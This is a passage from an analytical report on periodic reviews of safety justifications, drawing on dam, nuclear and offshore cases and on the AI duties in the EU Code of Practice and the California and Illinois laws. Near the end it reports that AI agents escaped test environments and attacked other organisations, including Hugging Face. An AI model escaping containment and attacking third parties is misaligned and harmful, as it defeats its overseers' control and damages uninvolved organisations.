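On 7 February 2017, water flowing down the main spillway at Oroville Dam got into cracks and joints in the concrete and lifted part of the slab. The flow then tore out the weak rock underneath. Managers restricted the flow over the following days, partly to keep debris in the river from flooding the power station, and the lake rose over the emergency weir for the first time. The water reached only 1.6 feet above the weir, but it eroded the hillside back toward the weir so quickly that the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave.

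The Independent Forensic Team (2018) traced the failure to the original design and construction. Two professional associations had recommended the team's six specialists, and the owner and federal regulator had accepted them. The designers had specified concrete at least 15 inches thick, but drainpipes protruded into it, leaving seven inches or less above them. Cracks opened over the drains almost at once. Engineers first considered the cracks unusual, then decided they were normal and kept patching them.

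The California Department of Water Resources owned the dam. State inspectors and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversaw it, and FERC also required a review by independent consultants every five years. Geologists had recorded the poor rock during construction, yet every later review described the rock as good. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, quotes an interim memo in which the forensic team said it had seen no sign that anyone had compared the chute's design and construction with current practice. According to KQED, the team thought such a comparison would probably have exposed the problem.

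If each of eight reviews has an independent 50% chance of noticing bad rock, the chance that all eight miss it is one in 256, but if all eight start from the same wrong description, that chance stays close to one in two. Repeating a review therefore helps much less than the number of reviews suggests, unless the reviewers go back to the original records.

In the early to mid-2000s, when the owner of Oroville Dam was renewing its federal licence, outside groups used the original geological reports to argue that the hillside below the emergency spillway could erode. FERC asked the owner to look into it. In a short 2005 memorandum, the owner acknowledged that the rock contained shears, joints and weathered zones, but concluded that the spillway stood on "bedrock that will not erode" (quoted in Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018, *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes and Recommendations*).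 The outside groups were right, but the owner assessed their claim about its own dam.

An old probability estimate may have made the question seem unimportant. The designers had expected the emergency spillway to be used about once in 800 years, evidently in a flood too big for the main one. In 2017 it was used because the main spillway broke. The estimate did not cover that possibility because nobody had asked how likely it was.

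Hendron and colleagues, whom FERC had asked to examine its programme, disagreed with the forensic team on one point, thinking it equally plausible that seepage had washed soil from under the slab for 50 years until the slab sagged and caught the flow. Either way, the cracks and the poor foundation caused the failure, and a review of the design could have found both.

The forensic team concluded that more frequent inspections would not always be enough, and that an owner's responsibility went beyond complying with regulations. It called for reviews of the original design and construction, based on complete records and deeper than FERC's five-yearly ones. FERC changed its rules in December 2021, effective April 2022. Independent consultants now examine each dam every five years, alternating between a periodic inspection and a comprehensive assessment. The comprehensive assessment covers the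 original design, the construction history and the earlier analyses, and includes a study of how the dam could fail and how great the risk is. FERC-regulated dams therefore get a thorough review every ten years, much like the one the NRC declined to require for reactors.

### Hamaoka and evidence chosen before the review

Reviewers can also properly assess evidence that somebody has already selected. Chubu Electric had to estimate the strongest shaking its Hamaoka plant might experience before it could restart units 3 and 4. The plant, in central Japan, stands above a major boundary between tectonic plates. The company told the Nuclear Regulation Authority that it had generated 20 simulated earthquake waves at random and chosen one close to the average. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it had instead asked a contractor to pick favourable results from more than 1,000, and in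 some cases from nearly 30,000.

The authority broadly accepted the estimate in September 2023. ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks* gives the maximum as 1,200 gal, a unit of acceleration. A whistleblower told the authority about the selection in February 2025, and Chubu made it public in January 2026.

Chubu told the authority in a report on 31 March 2026 that it had, since at least 2018, used methods other than those it had presented, and that it had deliberately chosen waves that were not average (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits N-Plant Data Fraud Report* (2026)). Shinsuke Yamanaka, the authority's chairman, called this "a fabrication of screening data" (Jiji Press' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026)). In July the authority's staff reported after an on-site inspection that the fraud had continued during their investigation,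 according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). They also said the company had overwritten data. Yamanaka suspected a cover-up, but the authority was still investigating whether executives had taken part.

The reviewers could miss this because they see only the submitted set of simulated waves. Suppose the waves have an average peak of 1,000 gal and a standard deviation of 200 gal. The average of 20 random waves will usually fall within about 45 gal of 1,000. But if an engineer runs 1,000 simulations, sorts them into 50 sets of 20, and submits only the set with the lowest average, that average will typically be about 900 gal. With 30,000 simulations and 1,500 sets, it will be about 850 gal. A reviewer can confirm that the chosen wave is the closest to the average of its set, but this check won't reveal how the set was selected.

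The Hamaoka case differs from Nimrod and Oroville, where nobody looked hard enough at the available evidence, and from TEPCO's handling of its tsunami estimates, where the company used a disagreement among experts to put off a decision. Better reasoning about the file could have helped in those three cases, but at Hamaoka the reviewers needed access to the simulations behind it.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

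Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the best-known criticism of safety cases. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argues that people interpret evidence to suit the goal they have been given. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will collect evidence of safety, while another asked to show that it is unsafe would look elsewhere and read the same test results differently.

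The bias can also spread to the regulator. In a 2014 exchange with Ladkin on the safety engineers' mailing list, Rae restates Leveson's point that a regulator who reads a persuasive argument tends to adopt its author's way of thinking instead of challenging it. At the coastal plant, a regulator who reads 900 pages about how the wall holds back five metres of water may check the concrete but not whether the water could rise higher.

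*Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, published by the MIT Energy Initiative, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which people write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. It cites the Nimrod report as naming safety cases a major contributor to the accident, but that is only part of the report's view. Haddon-Cave, its author, called the military's safety case regime ineffective and wasteful, but he also called the Nimrod's safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident, and he recommended reforming safety cases, not abolishing them. The aircraft's design flaws had gone undiscovered for decades before anyone had to write a safety case for it.

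In a 2014 reply to Rae, Ladkin asked why confirmation bias, if it is such a problem, does not plague civil aviation, where the engineers who check designs for the American regulator often work for the manufacturer. The question was fair then but looks weaker since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. After the crashes, congressional investigators criticised the regulator for delegating too much of the certification work to Boeing.

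An engineer who had worked on a railway safety case made a better reply in the same discussion. He agreed about the bias but thought it a human failing that affects every form of regulation. Under detailed rules, there is much more room for bias in deciding that a five-metre wall is enough than in measuring the wall during an inspection. He also found the safety case useful in itself. His project employed 50 people over three years, and the case helped the team keep track of which hazards they had dealt with as staff came and went.

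Researchers who develop safety cases have conceded part of the criticism. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli and colleagues argue that some objections rest on false premises, but they accept confirmation bias as a credible concern. They also call for research on what safety cases are supposed to achieve, which practices help or hinder that, and whether the results justify the effort. The need for this research after decades of use supports Leveson's criticism, but it does not show that the alternatives have better evidence behind them.

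Leveson and her critics are partly arguing about different uses of the safety case. Her objection is strongest when an operator uses it as a one-sided argument that its facility is safe, while her critics defend it as a record of reasoning that others can challenge. A regulator can require that record and also insist that someone challenge it.

### Ways of testing the argument

Regulators have several ways to get an operator's argument tested. The table shows how each might have fared in the three cases.

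| Remedy | Nimrod | Oroville | Hamaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's own calculations | Of little use while H73 lay unfinished | Might have shown that the slab was too thin and poorly anchored | Would have raised suspicion |
| Independent reviewers | Failed: the adviser did not read the reports | Failed: consultants accepted the wrong description of the rock | Reviewed only the selected waves |
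| Duty to search for counter-evidence | Would have drawn attention to old fuel leaks and the burst duct | Would have led to the construction records | Little use against deliberate deceit |
| Peer review between countries | Unlikely to reach one duct | Might have compared the design with modern practice | Unlikely to reach the raw data |
| Publication | Limited by military secrecy | Outsiders found the weak rock in old reports | Useful only if it included every simulation |

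A regulator that repeats important calculations, as the IAEA suggests, does not depend on the operator's arithmetic. But if it uses the operator's inputs, it will reproduce any mistakes in them. A discrepancy may also prove little. In the earthquake example, a regulator with a large simulation of its own would find that an honestly generated set of 20 waves averages 900 gal or less about one time in 80. A result that rare justifies asking for the other sets, but not accusing anyone. Regulators can also set the method, and the random numbers that generate the waves, before the operator runs anything, so that the operator cannot quietly discard a result it dislikes.

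QinetiQ was formally independent and Oroville's consultants had good reputations, but neither had a task that required them to disagree. An independent reviewer with a fixed fee, a short deadline and no access to original records will usually check only whether the operator's document is coherent. The forensic team at Oroville had nine months, full access and no duty to approve anything. It found design faults that earlier reviewers had missed, though it also knew where to look because the spillway had already failed.

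A duty to search for counter-evidence changes the question that reviewers start with. Haddon-Cave wanted the military to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", and he defended the "Mr Awkward" who asks difficult questions at the back of a meeting. Yet his six principles for a good case (succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite") mostly concern its length and authorship. A short case written in-house could still contain no attempt at refutation. An operator could meet a stricter duty by naming the assumptions whose failure would do most harm, saying what evidence would show each to be false, and recording who looked for it and where. For the coastal plant, the entry for the four-metre flood would have to say whether anyone had searched for older deposits from the sea. An operator could still fill in these entries carelessly, but the lack of a search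 would be harder to hide than a missing chapter. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation includes an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors, which gives them an example of an inadequate case.

Foreign reviewers have no stake in a national industry and have seen other plants. Under the European Union's amended nuclear safety directive, member states choose a common subject at least every six years and examine one another's work on it, starting with the management of ageing in 2017. These reviews compare national practice and rarely test an individual plant's calculations. An IAEA team reviewed Japan's regulator in 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima accident, and found the country's legal framework for nuclear safety comprehensive. Review teams that stay a week or two depend heavily on what the host country shows them.

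Publishing a safety argument opens it to people whom neither the operator nor the regulator would have chosen. At Oroville, outsiders with the old geological reports raised the right objection about 12 years before the spillway emergency, but nobody other than the owner answered it. Operators have legitimate reasons to withhold some material, since a map of a plant's weakest points would help a saboteur, but a summary alone gives outsiders little to check. A regulator could publish the flood and earthquake data, which would hardly help an attacker, and keep the layout of the safety equipment confidential.

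None of these uncovered the selection at Hamaoka. *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the authority learned of it through a legal channel for reporting violations in the nuclear industry. By then it had been reviewing the restart for about ten years. The authority could not see from the file how the company had chosen the waves, but the law gave someone who knew a way to report it.

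## Evidence on whether repeated justification reduces accidents

Re-justification is expensive for operators and takes up engineers' time that could go to repairs. It is hard to tell whether it prevents accidents, mainly because major accidents are rare. No disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in the British North Sea since the safety case regulations took effect in 1993. But if such disasters happened once every 25 years on average under the old rules, there would be about a 27% chance of going those 33 years without one even if the regulations had no effect.

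Other things changed at the same time as the regulations. Operators fitted emergency shutdown valves to their pipelines under separate rules from 1989, newer platforms needed fewer people, and companies had reason to cut staff and maintenance when oil prices fell. The government put every installation under the new rules within a few years, so researchers have no similar platforms under the old rules for comparison.

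The evidence is strong that reviews find problems, moderate that they get problems fixed, and weak that they prevent accidents.

### Three official evaluations

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) combined two studies by the regulator itself with three by Aberdeen University. The university's researchers interviewed 78 managers at 21 operators and rig owners and at four contractors. They also gave questionnaires to workers waiting for flights offshore, and 1,102 replied.

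The researchers estimated that by the end of 1995 the industry would have spent between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion because of the regulations, about half of its total safety spending in response to Piper Alpha. The 19 companies with detailed figures spent about £135 million on preparing safety cases and £780 million on physical changes, including £202 million for temporary refuges. They could identify less than £20 million in financial benefits. HSE's economists had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, mostly from fewer ordinary accidents, but it was too early to test that forecast.

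Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 named Lord Cullen's report as the main influence. Among workers, 72% said requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. That is encouraging, but confidence is a weak measure of safety, and the researchers surveyed only people who still had work offshore.

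Charles Woolfson, a Glasgow professor, was more sceptical in The Independent in 1993. He thought it was too soon to judge HSE but questioned how much workers had taken part in writing the safety cases. Operators had a history of not inviting back people who raised safety concerns, and only 30% of the workforce belonged to a union. The 1995 survey partly supports him. Few workers had played any active part, about a third of safety representatives felt poorly informed about their installation's case, and more than one in five workers thought HSE wrote the cases.

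HSE reviewed *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* and *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* together, completing both reviews in 2020. It received survey responses from 27 people in the industry, 17 safety representatives and 14 of its own inspectors, then held follow-up workshops and interviews. Of those who answered the question, 20 of 21 in the industry, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors agreed that the safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards. The one person who disagreed wrote that the whole management system controls the hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read".

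These respondents know the regime well, but they work in it, and many may never have worked under another. Neither review compares accident or leak rates before and after the rules changed. For the 2005 regulations, HSE calculated that a production platform would need about six submissions over 25 years instead of 16, and argued that inspectors could use the time saved for offshore inspections. It did not measure whether the extra inspections made platforms safer.

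The 2015 review covered only the move to the new rules. The move cost the owners of 320 installations about £43 million, roughly £23 million less than HSE had expected. Respondents thought that the rules had maintained workers' protection without improving it. They also complained that safety cases were getting too long to be useful to crews, a complaint Thompson and Taylor made in 2018. HSE left the continuing costs and effects for its next review.

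### Finding problems

By March 1995, HSE's assessors had raised 588 issues serious enough to prevent, or possibly prevent, acceptance of a safety case. The first Magnox reviews, the NRC's comparison of ten older plants with current criteria, and its flood re-evaluations after Fukushima also found many problems.

These results are convincing because each plant serves as its own comparison. Systematic review found problems that had remained through years of routine inspections.

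Nobody knows what share of problems reviews find, because missed problems are usually discovered only after an accident, as at Oroville Dam. The support is therefore strong for reviews in which someone rechecks the original evidence, and much weaker for reviews that update the previous report.

### Getting problems fixed

HSE staff looked at what happened to the issues the regulator had raised on a small sample of safety cases. About 10% led to tangible improvements, such as engineering changes. The rest changed only the paperwork, with operators clarifying their argument on 45% of the issues and sending more information on the other 45%.

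This probably understates the effect, because operators knew that HSE would examine their cases and had a reason to make improvements before submitting them. HSE thought this indirect effect might be at least as large as the direct one, but could not measure it. Some of the direct changes were substantial. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform after HSE asked about catastrophic mooring failure, and the owner of a drilling rig withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain. The changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each.

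It is harder to say how much of this work the regulations caused. The same 19 companies had already spent £878 million on safety between 1988 and 1992, more than half of it on the shutdown valves that other rules required. Many told the researchers they struggled to separate what they spent on safety cases from what they would have spent anyway.

Some known problems also go unfixed for years, as the low dyke at Blayais did. American operators' flood improvements after Fukushima were mostly voluntary, whereas France's reviews come with binding conditions and have led to major modifications across whole series of reactors. Reviews seem to achieve more when the regulator can require the work and set a deadline.

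Thirty years of safety cases have not made offshore operators consistently good at routine controls. In December 2025 HSE reported serious failings in process isolation, which means closing off a section of equipment and making it safe before people work on it (*Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk*, 2025). A similar failure set off the Piper Alpha disaster. The training company Astutis reports that HSE rated 30% of the topics it inspected offshore in 2024 as poor or worse, but HSE inspects weak performers more often, so this is not a representative sample of the industry.

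Sources also disagree about maintenance backlogs. OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) reports a falling backlog of maintenance hours, but an RMT union representative told a meeting in May 2025 that backlogs were not being dealt with, according to HSE (2025).

### Leaks offshore

Oil and gas leaks happen often enough to be counted, and a leak that ignites can become a disaster. HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report* (2025) defines hydrocarbon releases to include unintended escapes of oil or gas that cause a fire or explosion, or that require action to prevent one or limit its effects.

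The figures in the table come from Energy Voice for 1994 and 2011, HSE (2022) for 2021, and HSE's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) for the last two years. HSE has not validated the figures for those last two years. Reporting practice changed in 2014 and 2015, so the earlier and later figures are not strictly comparable.

| Year | Hydrocarbon releases |
|---|---|
| 1994 | More than 300 (the peak) |
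| 2011 | Just over 100 |
| 2021 | 91 |
| 2024 | 92 |
| 2025 | 67 |

In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp (2021) found that releases fell by an average of 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011, after allowing for the age and type of installation and other factors. They credited the safety case regime, according to Energy Voice. Over 16 years that is a fall of about 40%, compared with roughly two-thirds in the raw numbers.

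The steady decline in leaks is the best evidence that the safety case regime works, especially as many platforms were getting older. But nearly every installation was under the regime throughout those years, and HSE's *Offshore statistics* lists no leak data from before 1992, the year of the regulations. These figures therefore cannot show how fast leaks would have fallen without the regime. Some of the decline may also be due to the large fall in British oil and gas production since about 2000, and to old fields often needing less equipment under high pressure.

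Even if the regime caused the decline, the first safety case or the inspections that followed might have been responsible, rather than the later reviews. Thorough reviews fall due in different years on different platforms, so researchers could test this by comparing the change in leaks on each platform after its review with the change over the same period on platforms whose reviews were not due. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

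Large leaks have fallen more strikingly. Between 1992 and 2012 HSE recorded 192 major releases, more than nine a year. An industry representative told Offshore Technology that the number had fallen from 20 a year to four or five. OEUK counted none from 2020 to 2024, and HSE lists none for 2025. If the true rate were still four a year, six years without a major release would be almost impossible by chance. Changes in classification may explain part of the fall, however. HSE told the same meeting in May 2025 that it had downgraded some significant gas releases because of their location or their limited potential to escalate.

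HSE also credits other measures with recent progress. In 2018 it told the industry that safety performance was stagnating, and operators responded by adopting a set of leadership principles (HSE's *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025)). From January 2022, HSE inspected 13 operators against the principles, and it says this programme led to major safety improvements (HSE 2025). Safety cases were compulsory throughout the period of stagnation, so they cannot explain the later improvement.

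### Deaths offshore

Oil and Gas Advancement reports eight deaths in the ten years to 2014/15, and HSE reports four in the ten years to 2021. These totals exclude helicopter crashes, one of which killed 16 people in 2009. The numbers are too small to show a clear trend, and many of these deaths have little to do with safety cases. For example, the one person who died in 2014/15 fell from height.

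Smallman (1994), in *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, noted that safety in British waters was normally good but that major disasters had raised the death toll. At four deaths in ten years, it would take more than 400 years to reach the 167 deaths of the Piper Alpha disaster. An industry could halve its ordinary accidents without becoming any less likely to lose a platform.

### Calculated risk

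When accidents are too rare for counts to be useful, engineers calculate the risk instead. HSE's staff found 13 safety cases with enough data to estimate the risk before and after the operator's planned improvements. Expected deaths across the installations fell from four a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and expected deaths on the other ten fell by about half.

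HSE called this a potential reduction because operators had not finished the work, and did not attribute it solely to the regulations. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* soon dropped both caveats, reporting that the evaluation had estimated that the regime had already cut average risk by about 70%.

The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce. If the rest of the industry had been equally dangerous, the calculations would imply 50 deaths a year before the work and 15 after it, but HSE later recorded fewer than one a year. This check is crude, because the sample may not be typical and many of the calculated deaths come from disasters that would not happen in most decades, but it suggests that the totals are unreliable. The percentage reduction is more trustworthy, since an error that changes both figures by the same proportion cancels out.

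The usual measure of accident risk at nuclear plants is core-damage frequency, the calculated chance per year that the reactor's fuel will overheat and be severely damaged. An operator can estimate how much a particular modification lowers this frequency, but no regulator appears to have published a figure for how much periodic reviews in general have lowered it. Such a figure would be hard to interpret, because a good review changes how the frequency is calculated as well as the plant itself.

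Suppose the coastal plant's operator has calculated a rate of four core-damage accidents per 100,000 years, all from faults inside the plant. Reviewers then add the seven-metre flood, which they expect once in 5,000 years and which would damage the core half the time. A higher wall would remove 90% of the flood risk.

| Stage | Internal faults | Flood | Total per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
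| Before the review | 4 | Not counted | 4 |
| After reviewers add the flood | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| After the operator raises the wall | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The review cut the plant's risk by almost two-thirds, but comparing the first total with the last suggests that it made the plant slightly more dangerous. An operator that ignored the flood and halved the internal faults could report a 50% improvement, although the true risk would have fallen only from 14 to 12. TEPCO's published risk estimates for Fukushima Daiichi had the same weakness.

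### The United States and Europe

The meltdown records of the United States and western Europe don't show whether periodic reviews make nuclear plants safer. The United States has no ten-year review, while such reviews are normal in western Europe, and neither has had a core meltdown at a power station in the past 40 years. Suppose each fleet ran for 4,000 reactor-years in that time, and that the true risk was one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years without reviews and one in 50,000 with them. There would still be a 62% chance that neither fleet had a meltdown, so the equal records are compatible with reviews making plants five times safer or making no difference.

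Countries that require periodic reviews also differ from the United States in other ways. Britain built gas-cooled reactors, France built long series of nearly identical ones, and American plants vary widely in design and ownership. The NRC also relies on continuous oversight, and sites face different floods and earthquakes. The fleets learn from each other too, so an American plant may benefit from a fault that a European review uncovered. Japanese operators carried out periodic reviews, but Japan still had the worst accident since Chernobyl. Those reviews did not require a new flood estimate, so Fukushima is better evidence about what a review must cover than about whether to hold one. Researchers could learn more by comparing events that went part of the way to a meltdown, such as the flood at Blayais, because these are more common than meltdowns.

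The evidence that reviews prevent accidents is weak, but that does not show that they fail to. If reviews find dangerous faults and operators repair some of them, some of those repairs have probably prevented accidents, though nobody can say how many. The clearest case is Tokai Daini in Japan, where a higher wall around the seawater pumps helped the plant get through the 2011 tsunami. However, the local prefecture's new tsunami estimate prompted that work, not a scheduled review.

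## Existing duties to update the safety justification of AI models

Companies that offer the most capable AI models already have to update the safety justification for some of them. These duties come from laws in the European Union and some American states, from a voluntary European code of practice, and from the companies' own policies. Some require a company to re-examine its argument that a particular model is safe enough. Others only require it to check its procedures, much as a British inspector can examine how an offshore operator reviews its safety case without examining the case itself.

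### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules for models apply to those that can do many different tasks and may pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among its examples. Companies that provide such models must assess and reduce these risks.

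The Act sets no interval for repeating the assessment. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's request, sets deadlines. Signing the Code is optional, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Most of the companies concerned have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The deadlines are therefore commitments by the signatories rather than rules of the Act, and meeting them is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the law. The requirements for Britain's nuclear reviews are similarly divided between law and guidance.

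### What a signatory has to justify

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires a signatory to write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, before it puts a model on the market. The company must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and explain what safety margin it has allowed. Under Measure 7.2, it must also list the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold.

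Under this last requirement, the operator of the coastal plant would have had to write down in 1975 that evidence of floods above five metres would invalidate its safety case. When geologists found the sand layers in 1995, the operator could still have disputed how to interpret the layers, but it could hardly have denied that the interpretation mattered to its safety case.

Within limits, each company chooses the standard it has to meet, whereas the French nuclear regulator chose the safety objectives for EDF's fourth reviews. In its Framework, a document that describes how it manages systemic risk, the company defines measurable tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and explains when it considers the risk acceptable. Its tests must be at least state of the art, so a review in 2027 cannot rely on methods from 2025 that have become outdated. If the company finds that a risk is unacceptable,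 it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the model again before going on.

### When the justification has to be reopened

Measure 7.6 combines triggered and scheduled reviews. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The examples of such grounds are:

- one of the conditions that the company listed in the report has come about;
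- the model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use;
- people use the model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way;
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred with the model or a similar one;
- new developments cast serious doubt on the earlier tests or risk assessment, or have greatly improved the methods of testing.

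An incident with one company's model can oblige another company to review its safety justification for a similar model, just as a nuclear operator has to learn from events at other plants.

If the company plans a change itself, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time", with no limit in days. It must then give the AI Office access to the finished update within five business days. The company may delay this by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report at once and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith.

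The scheduled part of Measure 7.6 covers models that are among a company's most capable on the market. For these the company must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless one of the following exemptions applies:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report;
- the company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
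- the company considers the model about as safe as a reference model that meets the Code's criteria, or safer, for every systemic risk it has identified.

Every update requires a full assessment, in which the company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. The company may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. Reuse saves work but can carry an old mistake into the new report, as happened at Oroville Dam.

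Measure 1.3 separately requires a signatory to assess its Framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that its staff are not following it. The signatory considers whether its procedures suit its models now and for the next 12 months, and lists any occasions when it broke those procedures.

### A model on sale for a year

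Suppose a signatory starts selling its most capable model on 1 September 2026. The table follows the natural reading of the measure, in which each update restarts the six-month period.

| Date | Event | Duty under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | The model goes on sale | Full assessment and Model Report by this date |
| October 2026 | The company redesigns the menus in its app | None |
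| 1 December 2026 | The model gets a tool for running programs on users' computers | Assessment and updated report before the tool goes live; next scheduled update by 1 June |
| 10 January 2027 | Researchers publish an easy way round the filter on questions about dangerous germs, a condition listed in the report | Update within a reasonable time; the company sends it on 1 February, so the next is due by 1 August |
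| March to June 2027 | The company trains the model a little further, three times | None, if the changes are not material even when added together |
| 1 August 2027 | Six months have passed, and a more capable model is due on 20 August | None, because of the exemption for models about to be overtaken |
| 1 September 2027 | The model has been on sale for a year | Framework assessment |

The exemption on 1 August applies only if the new model is released on time. If the company expected to release it in October, it would have to send the AI Office an update, because the spring training changed the existing model's capabilities. Only a material change triggers a review, but any change rules out the exemption for unchanged models, so small changes can still require an update at the six-month date. The coastal plant had no such rule when its flood estimate rose in steps of 20 cm.

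If the company instead leaves the model unchanged after 1 February and has no successor ready, it is exempt on 1 August, no matter how much outsiders have learned since February about how to misuse the model. It would still owe an update if the new knowledge materially undermined its justification, but without a scheduled review of the model, the company would have to recognise this itself.

### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

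The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, and require a company to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its first tool, and keeps these powers for when discussion is not enough.

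A company does not have to wait for the AI Office to accept its Model Report before selling the model. In this respect, the report is more like the offshore thorough review, for which the regulator only acknowledges a summary, than the original offshore safety case. But the AI Office receives the whole report.

By early December 2026 the AI Office had publicly used only its power to demand information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner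 in charge, said the companies had answered the questions on safety and her staff were analysing the replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

In the summer of 2026 the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a second round of questions in early November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. For a signatory, this last question comes close to asking whether it has updated its Model Reports, since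 a serious incident is one of the listed grounds for an update.

Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Measure 9.3 requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Virkkunen also suggested that companies do not always know what their agents are doing. If so, neither this deadline nor a triggered update can work reliably.

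Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The AI Act's research exemptions complicate the legal position because the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment.

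The AI Office may also have too few staff to check what companies tell it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. Pour Demain also joined an open letter, summarised by Uuk, which says that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The report and the letter come partly from the same campaigners, but the point about declarations follows from the Code itself. The company decides whether a change is material, whether an exemption applies and whether the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can correct these judgements only after looking into them.

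### State laws in America

California enacted SB 53, a binding law, in September 2025 (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Its most extensive duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

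The company must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, so it can break the law by ignoring its own procedures, as a British offshore operator can.

The company must publish a transparency report when it releases a model or a substantially modified version of one. The report includes summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The company's own framework must set out how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A model that stays on sale without such a modification needs no further transparency report, however old it gets. The company must report a serious incident within 15 days, but the act does not expressly require it to reassess the model afterwards.

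SB 53 also covers models that a company uses internally, which may be more capable than those it sells. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from this use. The summaries are confidential, and the office does not have to approve them. Because the duty applies to "any" assessment, a company with no new assessment may have nothing to send.

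Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's act, it requires a framework that the company updates every year, reports on new or substantially modified models, and periodic summaries of risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Unlike California's act, it also requires an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The act also sets rules for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and for publishing the audit report.

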